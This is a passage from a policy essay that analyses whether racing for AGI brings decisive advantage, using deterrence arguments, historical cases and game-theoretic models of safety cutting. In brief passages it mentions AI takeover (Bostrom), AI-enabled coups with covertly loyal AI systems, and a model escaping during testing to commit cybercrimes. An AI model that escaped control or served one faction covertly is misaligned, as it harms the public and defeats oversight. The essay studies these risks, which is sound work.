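With a 99% success rate per weapon, winning would have to be worth six and a half times the damage from retaliation. The numbers are invented, and real damage would depend on how many weapons survived. But the last row supports the worry that deterrence would lose most of its effect if an attacker could be almost perfectly reliable and knew it.

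*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that AGI gives its owner absolute domination and leaves the loser unable to strike back. This is the strongest form of premise 3, so the model's results can't be evidence for that premise.

The political scientist James Fearon gives the fullest case against the assumption in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He mainly argues that nobody could know the strike would work. Thousands of steps, many of them physical, would have to go right together the first time, and no country can rehearse a real attack on another's arsenal. An AI could run simulations, but the results would be only as good as their assumptions, which nobody could check.

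The defender can also make the attacker's task harder by spreading decoys, keeping bombers in the air and choosing random routes that no amount of intelligence can predict. Even perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. If countries did that, everyone would be in more danger, including the leader in AI.

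A cyberattack may not have to succeed against each weapon separately, because one break-in to a command system could disable them all at once. That makes it more worrying than attacking the weapons one by one. Fearon replies that states can disconnect command systems from outside networks, and that the damage would probably be temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered.

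If Fearon is right, greater wealth and better conventional forces would not let a leader in AI conquer a nuclear-armed state. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of America's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

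Most countries, however, have no nuclear weapons, so Fearon's argument offers them little reassurance unless a nuclear power protects them. He also accepts that better targeting could help a country seize disputed territory, and that China might use it to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A leader in AI could therefore gain real political power over much of the world without being able to dictate to the United States, China or Russia.

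### Adaptation, and whether AI could outrun it

Outside the nuclear domain, the main objection is that opponents adapt. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a Perry World House essay, argues that war rewards unpredictability, which limits what even a perfect planner can do. If an attacker tosses a coin to choose between two equally good routes and the defender can guard only one, even the most intelligent defender will guess wrong half the time. In Ukraine, both armies have adapted to drones by using jamming and simple netting.

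Weisiger also expects the enemy to concentrate its attacks on any system that works well, so an army that relies on AI will need constant replacements. Fearon argues that even if an AI has a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, somebody has to build the factories, settle thousands of design choices and train the people who will use it before the first batch is ready. The follower may be better at this. If China could build ten drones for every American one, a slightly better American design might not matter much.

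How large a lead would have to be is also unclear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think dominance may depend more on the size of the gap than on reaching a particular level of AI, though racing advocates often seem to assume that AI past some level would dominate everything below it. A country with AI at level 30 might dominate one with AI at level 15 but not one at level 29. In Grace's summary of AI researcher Paul Christiano's view, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A team with a hundred billion dollars would need only a 100-fold rise, but that is still a large gain to achieve before anyone copies it.

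As the gap grows, rivals can steal the model, sabotage the project or, in the extreme, attack its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, while withstanding the most determined states requires the fifth.

The best argument that a lead could bring control is that AI could advance faster than anyone can adapt. Generous and colleagues describe defence planning as an attempt to keep a country's own weapons development in step with the science available to its enemies. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years. If a rival's AI found a weakness in one of these systems next year, the fix could take until the late 2030s.

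Slow production hurts defenders as well as attackers. This argument is strongest where the attacker needs only software but the defender has to replace hardware. It is weaker for missile submarines, which are already at sea, because the attacker would also have to build the sensors and weapons needed to find them all. Generous and colleagues suggest keeping many different means of retaliation ready so that one discovery could not defeat them all, though they admit that this could start an arms race.

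Speed may not favour a single winner. pimpale expects today's methods to take months or years to produce strongly superintelligent AI, rather than hours or weeks, which would give several projects time to reach that level at about the same time. Very fast progress also makes it more likely that the leader will lose control of its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that no country would then hold the advantage, as part of their wider argument that racing defeats its own purpose.

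### HMS *Dreadnought*

The Royal Navy completed HMS *Dreadnought* in December 1906. The ship carried ten heavy guns where most battleships had four, and steam turbines made it about three knots faster. Older battleships could no longer fight it on equal terms. Britain had more of those older ships than any other country, so *Dreadnought* erased much of Britain's lead. Germany could now compete by matching a handful of new ships instead of a fleet that had taken decades to build.

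Britain had good reason to go ahead. American and Japanese designers were already working on similar ships, so holding back would probably have protected the old fleet's value only briefly.

Germany commissioned its first dreadnought, the *Nassau*, in October 1909, almost three years after Britain's. It also had to widen the Kiel Canal for such ships and did not finish until the summer of 1914. Britain issued no ultimatum during those years. Admiral John Fisher, who had pushed the new design through, reportedly suggested to King Edward VII a surprise attack on the German fleet, and the king told him he must be mad.

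When war began in August 1914, Britain had roughly 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17. It used them to blockade Germany and keep the German fleet in port for most of the war. Britain gained this large military advantage by outbuilding Germany for eight years, since being first with the dreadnought design had given it only a head start.

The United States may be in a similar position today. It spends more on its armed forces than any other country, and it would lose the most if cheap autonomous weapons made aircraft carriers easy targets.

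### The American atomic monopoly

Only the United States had atomic weapons between 1945 and August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. That monopoly was not enough to let Washington dictate terms. During those years, Moscow tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, blockaded West Berlin that June, and turned down an American plan for international control of atomic energy.

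One reason was that the United States had so few bombs: about nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but not to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union could therefore punish America's allies without nuclear weapons. A commenter on Grace's summary points out that it had also just survived losing a huge part of its territory and industry to Germany.

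The United States was also unwilling to use its nuclear lead. pimpale recounts that senior military figures favoured a preventive war, but the idea never got past a strategy exercise. Stalin could reasonably guess that President Harry Truman would not destroy Moscow over Berlin. Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, balked at the likely deaths even when the American arsenal was far larger: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

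The US nuclear monopoly may still have had some effect, though one closer to deterrence than to control. It probably made Stalin more careful about attacking the aircraft that supplied West Berlin, and he lifted the blockade in May 1949.

A leader in AI could copy its best model as often as its chips allowed, whereas the United States had to wait for plutonium to build more atomic bombs. But the AI leader would still have to build large numbers of any weapons its model designed, and do so before rivals caught up. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, while the leads measured so far in AI have lasted months.

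Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a group of people to use such a lead to take control. One reason, given in Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, is that people hesitate to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. The atomic case may therefore be a poor guide to how an AI acting for itself would behave, though it remains a fair guide to how governments would.

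### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet by keeping messages secret and proving who sent them. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so the affected cryptography has to be replaced with newer methods. The companies told the US government promptly, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the government's "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics, did not share the weaknesses.

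Generous and colleagues had used a very similar example a year earlier to show how AI changes the economics of research. Six experts paid $20,000 a month each cost $1.44 million a year, and in that time they might produce one promising idea for factoring large numbers, the problem behind much of today's encryption. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At 30 cents an idea, the agents would be better value even if each of their ideas were four million times less likely to work. This only holds where ideas are cheap to test, as with code-breaking methods that a computer can check, but not with new missiles, which somebody has to build and fly.

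The findings are probably the closest public example so far of a lead in AI yielding something a spy agency would badly want. If only one country could break its rivals' encryption, it might read their military orders and diplomatic messages. Outsiders can't tell how close these weaknesses come to allowing this, because the companies did not name the affected encryption methods. Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) cites press reports whose sources said that RSA-2048, a widely used standard, was not at immediate risk.

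The two rival companies made the discovery within months of each other, and their statement warns that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The advantage also depends on secrecy. pimpale distinguishes weapons that still work after everyone knows about them, such as nuclear bombs, from those that a warned opponent can neutralise. A broken code is the second kind, because the other side can change it.

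Switching to new encryption standards takes time, though. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Slower organisations will be exposed for longer, and a spy agency that has stored old encrypted messages could read them even after the switch. Whoever learned of the weaknesses first could therefore have gained months or years of valuable intelligence. But reading a rival's messages does not disarm it, and by publishing a warning, the US government and the companies gave up part of whatever advantage they had.

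### Who would hold the power

Two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, knew about these cryptographic weaknesses before any government did, although Trump, Bessent and Gao all talk about AI as something a country wins. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, asked them to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Sabah describes a milder request, to pause the work or confine it to small teams. The companies appear to be continuing. In their statement, they apply the argument for racing to cryptography, saying that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

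The government still had power over the companies. The Commerce Department had shown in June that it could force Anthropic to restrict its best models, and Congress could go much further. But the government could only control what it knew about, and it depended on the companies to report these findings. It would depend on them even more if their models kept producing discoveries that few officials could understand.

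A foreign government might also gain a share of the power through espionage. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Financial Times judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's security to be at or slightly below the third level of RAND's five-level scale. At that level, the companies can resist ordinary attacks but not espionage by foreign states.

Control could also end up with a handful of people inside the government or a company. Grace distinguishes the people who work on a project from those who control it. More than 100,000 people worked on the atomic bomb, but the president decided whether to use it. Even so, a president who wanted to use the armed forces against the public would need thousands of officers and soldiers to obey. AI could remove that safeguard. A footnote in Fearon's chapter cites a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on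 "AI-enabled coups", in which a head of state, a general or the head of an AI project gains a workforce of AI systems loyal to one person. Those systems could run drones and robots as well as offices, and their loyalty might be hard to detect. Amodei similarly worries that autonomous weapons could leave too few "fingers on the button", The Decoder reports.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) supports a national effort to build superintelligence and calls for safeguards like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use it unchecked. But under that chain of command, an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. A better safeguard might require agreement from several people who answer to different institutions, though each extra approval would slow the project.

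Ordinary commerce spreads some of this power. Grace points out that AI could become far more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if many organisations used copies of it for different purposes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now sell access to very capable models to almost anyone who can pay. But they also test stronger models in private, and those models found the weaknesses in cryptography.

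## Why rivals cut safety although all fear the result

In 2023 Dario Amodei put the chance that AGI would cause a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%, and his company has kept building more capable models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects similar warnings from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Each may keep building because he thinks his own company would be more careful than its rivals. Another explanation, based on Premise 4, is that every developer may be choosing sensibly given what the others do, and together they may still bring about the result they all fear.

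### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two mathematicians at RAND, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, developed its best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, in 1950. In it, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both betray than if both stay silent.

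A race for AI can have the same structure. Suppose countries A and B must each decide whether to race or hold back. Winning safely is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth 0 and, for now, losing is also worth 0. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, while a country that races alone is sure to win. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if one country races, 30% if both do and zero if neither does. Their expected values are:

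| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 90 |
| A races | A 90, B 0 | A 35, B 35 |

If B holds back, A gets 90 by racing and 50 by holding back. If B races, A gets 35 by racing and nothing by holding back. So A races either way, and so does B, and they end up with 35 each when they could have had 50. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. A greater fear of catastrophe doesn't change this, because even if the joint risk were 99%, racing would be worth 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, which is still more than nothing.

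That result depends on losing being as bad as a catastrophe. Suppose instead that living under a rival's lead is worth 40. A country that holds back while its rival races now expects 0.9 × 40 = 36. If both race and the joint risk is *r*, each expects (1 − *r*) × (100 + 40)/2, or 70(1 − *r*). This is more than 36 only while *r* is below about 49%. The same calculation for other values of losing gives:

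| Value of losing | Joint risk below which it pays to match a racing rival |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 70% |
| 40 | 49% |
| 60 | 32.5% |
| 80 | 20% |
| 100 | 10% |

How much danger a country will accept depends on how bad it thinks losing would be. Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away. A government that took him literally would see almost no value in a future where it lost, and would race at almost any risk. An executive worried about losing to another American company should accept much less risk. But nobody has lived in a world dominated by a rival's superintelligence, so two careful governments could agree exactly on the danger of AI, disagree about how bad losing would be, and make opposite choices.

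If losing is worth 80 or more, neither country gains by racing alone, so both can hold back. If losing is worth less, even risks above these limits don't make both hold back. If losing is worth 40 and the joint risk is 60%, for example, a country would rather stand aside than join a rival that is already racing. But it would rather race alone, which is worth 90, than have both hold back, which is worth 70. In this situation, which game theorists call chicken, each country would want to be the one that races, and might try to convince the other that it will never back down.

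### When both could hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines when two countries could both hold back with neither having a reason to stop. In its game, one of the two is certain to develop AGI. That country receives *A* and the other receives *B*. Each chooses a normal pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first is *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

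Suppose the rival keeps to the normal pace. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, and being first instead of second is worth *A* − *B*. It therefore pays to accelerate if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

With *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.2, the left side is 0.3 × 60 = 18. If *c* is 10, both countries accelerate and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 30, a country has no reason to accelerate while its rival keeps to the normal pace, so both can stay at that pace.

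Mutual acceleration also remains an equilibrium, however large *c* is. Once its rival accelerates, a country bears *c* whatever it does, so it may as well accelerate too and improve its own chance of winning. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because both countries prefer that neither accelerates, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to. So even when both believe the danger is greater than the prize, each also needs a reason to trust the other.

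To get this result, Abraham and colleagues assume that two countries racing are no more dangerous than one, which they list as a limitation of their model. If a second racer adds enough danger, as in the game of chicken above, a country may prefer to stay out of the race. They also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. A country that thinks the danger is a hoax would accelerate even if its rival were right to be afraid.

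In a version with many rounds, AGI might arrive in any round, and until then both countries earn something from lesser AI. They could agree to go slowly, with each threatening to accelerate for good if the other ever does. The threat works if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and both countries earn more in the meantime by going slowly together than by accelerating together. It is weak if AGI could arrive in the next round, because a country that broke the agreement might win before it was punished. By this logic, restraint would become harder to sustain as AGI seemed closer, which is probably when it would matter most.

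It is unclear whether two countries would be better off financially, while the race lasts, if both went slowly. They would have fewer new products to sell, but if both accelerated, they would spend more for the same even chance of winning.

### How much safety a leader can afford

Safety is a matter of degree, since developers can do more or less testing, for example. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who can choose any level of safety, and many later models of AI races build on it.

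In this model each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures its hostility to a rival's victory. *e* ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care which team succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

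Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then win, and its AI would succeed with a probability of almost *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It has no reason to overtake as long as

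*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking a challenge, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and hostility is 0.5, it can keep a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 without being overtaken, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety below 0.2, so winning would be worth just under 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the second team gains nothing by overtaking. With the same lead and a hostility of 1, the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

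The model scores each team by its capability minus its safety, so both are in the same units, and a lead of 1 equals everything a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If dropping them would save a developer ten months, a four-month lead counts as 0.4, which allows a safety level of 0.5 when hostility is 0.8. If precautions take only four months in total, the same lead counts as 1 and allows complete safety. So a leader can be safer either because it is further ahead or because safety takes less time.

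The formula supports Amodei's view that a comfortable lead gives a country time to be cautious. It also shows that halving hostility does as much good as doubling the lead. Chip controls meant to widen the American lead could be self-defeating if they made China much more hostile to an American victory.

Armstrong and colleagues also examined what happens with more teams and with different amounts of information. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when chance sets each team's capability somewhere between 0 and 1:

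| Hostility | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every column, partly because the top two teams are likely to be closer together. The average gap between them is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which an industry split among more companies puts more of its resources into speed.

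An exception occurs when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own strength. Adding teams can then reduce the danger, because only weak teams take big risks and they seldom win against a large field.

The table also shows that the race is safest when teams don't know how they compare. A team without this knowledge can't respond to a rival close behind, so it chooses a moderate level of safety and keeps to it. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Today anyone can look up how the leading released models score on public tests, but not how unreleased models score.

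We cannot conclude that secrecy makes AI safer. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins and let luck affect the outcome too. In their model, a state with a score 0.1 higher than its rival's might win only 52% of the time when luck matters a great deal, but 99% of the time when it matters little.

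They found that if small leads decide the race, it is more dangerous for states to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. Otherwise, knowing each other's capabilities is safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a slower pace. Whether openness helps therefore depends on how much a small lead is worth, an uncertainty that also affects premises 1 to 3.

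### Close races and frustrated followers

In the Armstrong model, when everyone's capability is known, a closer race is always more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a closer race can also be less dangerous. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time, and each can use it now or wait to understand it better. A more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both.

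The follower's choice depends on how hostile and how capable it is. If it is only moderately hostile, or so far behind that it would probably lose even if it cut corners, it doesn't use the risky technology. In that case, the danger rises if it catches up. But if it is very hostile and nearly as capable as the leader, it gambles on technology it doesn't yet understand, and the danger falls if it catches up. Stafford and his co-authors compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners far behind give up and runners who are level don't want to be caught cheating, but one who is a little behind may see a short cut as the only chance of winning. In their model, greater hostility never reduces the danger.

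A bigger American lead therefore isn't always safer. In this model, American controls that left China hopelessly behind would reduce the danger, but controls that kept a hostile China just behind might increase it. Chinese AI models lag American ones by several months, and it is hard to say which case that fits.

Making a technology safer can also increase the danger, because rivals become more willing to use it. This effect, called risk compensation, can occur in the earlier game. Suppose losing is worth 40, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% if one country races and 55% if both do. Standing aside is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 and joining the race is worth 0.45 × 70 = 31.5, so only one country races. If researchers cut the two risks to 8% and 45%, standing aside is worth 0.92 × 40 = 36.8, but joining is worth 0.55 × 70 = 38.5. Both countries then race, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 10%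 to 45%.

A larger improvement would have helped. If the researchers had cut the joint risk to 5%, both countries would still have raced, but with less danger than before. Stafford and his co-authors likewise find that further safety improvements always help once a technology is safe enough, and that this point comes sooner when the rivals are more hostile. Hostile rivals already take large risks, so a safety improvement reduces their caution less.

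### How people played the race

All these models assume that rivals calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 341 people played an online race for money. Each player represented a company against one anonymous rival. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps.

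Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. If both players chose safe development, they got 1 point each, and if both chose unsafe, they got 2 each. If only one chose unsafe, that player got 2.4 points and the other got 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

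The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had done so in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. Players who tied for first faced the same kind of risk, but losers faced none.

Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the maximum risk. The table shows the average share of unsafe choices from the second round on and what each player could expect to earn in a race of average length.

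| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Points each if both always play safe | Points each if both always play unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 138 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

All the groups faced a dilemma except the 10% group, where two reckless players could expect to earn slightly more than two careful ones. With a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose unsafe gave up almost all of their expected earnings, yet people still chose unsafe more than half the time. Some of these choices made sense, because a single unsafe round was enough to beat a rival who always played safe, and in a nine-round race it brought only a 10% risk of a setback.

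The experimenters predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general taste for gambles would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose unsafe more often than the others, and the difference was statistically significant.

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. The odds that a player would make an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one. This fits the idea that each side's recklessness provokes the other's, although both players' choices also depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race.

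The paper is named for the effect of falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, a player's odds of choosing unsafe rose by about a third for each step they trailed. This estimate is barely significant at the usual threshold, and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, those ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns should be tested in a new experiment before anyone relies on them.

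In this laboratory game, people matched a stranger's recklessness for a few pounds, with no history of hostility between them. This shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how a government would behave with advisers, years to decide and its country's survival at stake. The game also had no control group that developed the technology without a rival, so its results can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

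Another difference matters more for premise 4. In the game, only a winner or tied player could suffer a setback, and only in proportion to its own unsafe choices, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm those who had been careful. That might make people more cautious, because they would be endangering others, or less cautious, because their own caution would no longer keep them safe.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested frontier language models in the same race and found that their strategies were more extreme and less varied than people's. This would matter to any government that asked such a model how to respond to a rival.

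### When competition makes companies safer

Competition can also push companies to spend more on safety when accidents happen often and annoy customers, because buyers prefer products that work. For example, language models sometimes make up facts, and Trout points out that a company that solved this problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies this in a model with one company that supplies a language model and several that build products on it. Competition generally makes the product companies invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits. But the supplier may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value that its safety work creates for others. Today, the frontier developers are the suppliers.

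Customers can reward only the safety they can see. Suppose one developer's models have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a more careful rival's have a 1-in-10,000 chance. Over ten years, the first developer has a 99% chance of causing no catastrophe and the second has a 99.9% chance. Their records would almost certainly look the same, although the first developer's models are ten times as dangerous. The careful developer would have spent more, and its customers would probably have no evidence that its models were safer.

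Many victims of a catastrophe would not be the developer's customers. Trout gives the example of a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. The victims could sue, but a company can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $50 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of doing $5 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $5 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $50 million.

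Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, wants governments to require developers to carry insurance against catastrophes. He thinks the race for market share is a bigger problem than developers' limited assets, and he doubts that Altman or Musk would behave very differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

A company's finances can make this worse. A company that is more likely to fail from falling behind than from causing an accident has less reason to spend on preventing accidents. Trout reviews studies of other industries, which find that companies in financial difficulty tend to have less safe products or more workplace injuries. The evidence is mixed on whether competition itself makes companies more careless about harm to outsiders. One study found that companies in more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, but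 later work contradicted it.

Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey shows what researchers think the field should do, but it doesn't measure how competition has affected spending.

Safety work for customers overlaps with work to prevent catastrophes. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably could help with both. But customers pay to prevent failures they have already seen, and a model that behaves well in all its ordinary work could still be dangerous in a situation no customer has tried.

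## When self-interest favours restraint

Customers may never reward a developer for preventing a catastrophe, but a catastrophe would harm developers and governments too. Several researchers argue that purely selfish rivals should sometimes hold back for this reason alone, even if AI is as powerful as advocates of racing say.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take two premises from the case for racing and follow them further than its supporters do. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear-armed rival. The other is that states know this and care above all about their own survival. If both are true, a state that races has to get past three dangers in turn:

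1. A rival would see the project as a threat to its existence, because superintelligence would cancel out its nuclear weapons. It might attack the data centres and chip factories before the project finished. It could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even a few small nuclear weapons, and hope that the war stayed limited.
2. If the project survived, the state would have built something that could defeat any army, including its own. An advantage this large would also require AI to improve too fast for rivals to respond, and the project's own safety researchers would have no more time than the rivals did.
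3. If the state kept control, the few people running the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. The United States could win a race to protect democracy and lose its own.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. Rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but that contradicts the second premise. The project might stay secret, but it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Or rivals might expect to win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem either. If China could steal the results, the United States would gain little, and if China couldn't steal them, it would have more reason to attack.

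They conclude that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma but a trust dilemma, another name for a coordination game in which each side will hold back if it expects the other to. In their illustration, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, apparently by mistake, since holding back would then be best even against a racing rival.)

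Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11%. On these numbers, a state could do better to hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

### Why a state might race anyway

The best reply is another example in the same paper. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it refrains, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control itself. So it goes ahead despite fearing the technology. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would too.

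The required confidence rises from 11% to 90% because the two examples value the outcomes differently. In the first, holding back together is worth ten times as much as racing together. In the second, a Chinese victory is as bad as extinction, and an American project is fairly safe. Katzke and Futerman would reply that the 10% leaves out the risks of war and tyranny at home. If those risks brought the total to 25%, the United States would do better to wait. People who accept both premises can therefore still disagree about whether to race, because the answer depends on probabilities that nobody can measure.

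A supporter of racing can also doubt the dangers. The United States might deter an attack on its data centres by threatening to retaliate, and it never attacked the Soviet bomb project while it was the only country with atomic weapons. The danger to democracy may also restrain Washington more than Beijing. A leader in Beijing might welcome a tool that concentrated power, though he would have to worry about whoever operated it.

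Another response is to reject the first premise and hold that AI brings a large advantage but not a decisive one. The danger of war is then smaller, but so is the need to be first. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could keep a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence. That may be hard in practice, because the same companies would use the same chips and many of the same methods to pursue both.

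### When two states would both accept a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be, compared with losing the race, before both states preferred to stop. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so they have a stake in the result. But the paper includes its formulas, so anyone can try other numbers.

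In their model, two states each decide whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses takes every precaution and has none. They base the 15% on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. The states' choices then depend on four quantities:

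- Δ, the capability gap between the leader and the follower
- *W*, the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- *C*, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, which both states suffer
- σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W* and a catastrophe −*C*. If *W* is 1 and *C* is 2, the drop from losing to catastrophe is twice the drop from winning to losing. Armstrong and colleagues' earlier model of AI races could not represent this, because no outcome in it was worse than a rival's victory at maximum hostility.

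If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races alone gains 0.15 in capability, since precautions slow it down by as much as they reduce the danger. With σ at 0.1, that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% if the two were level. It has no reason to break a joint pause as long as

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))*Q* − 1

where *Q* is its rival's chance of winning if both pause. It will pause even while its rival races if

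*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)*Q* − 1

With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give these results:

| Leader's chance of winning at equal pace | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above | In between |
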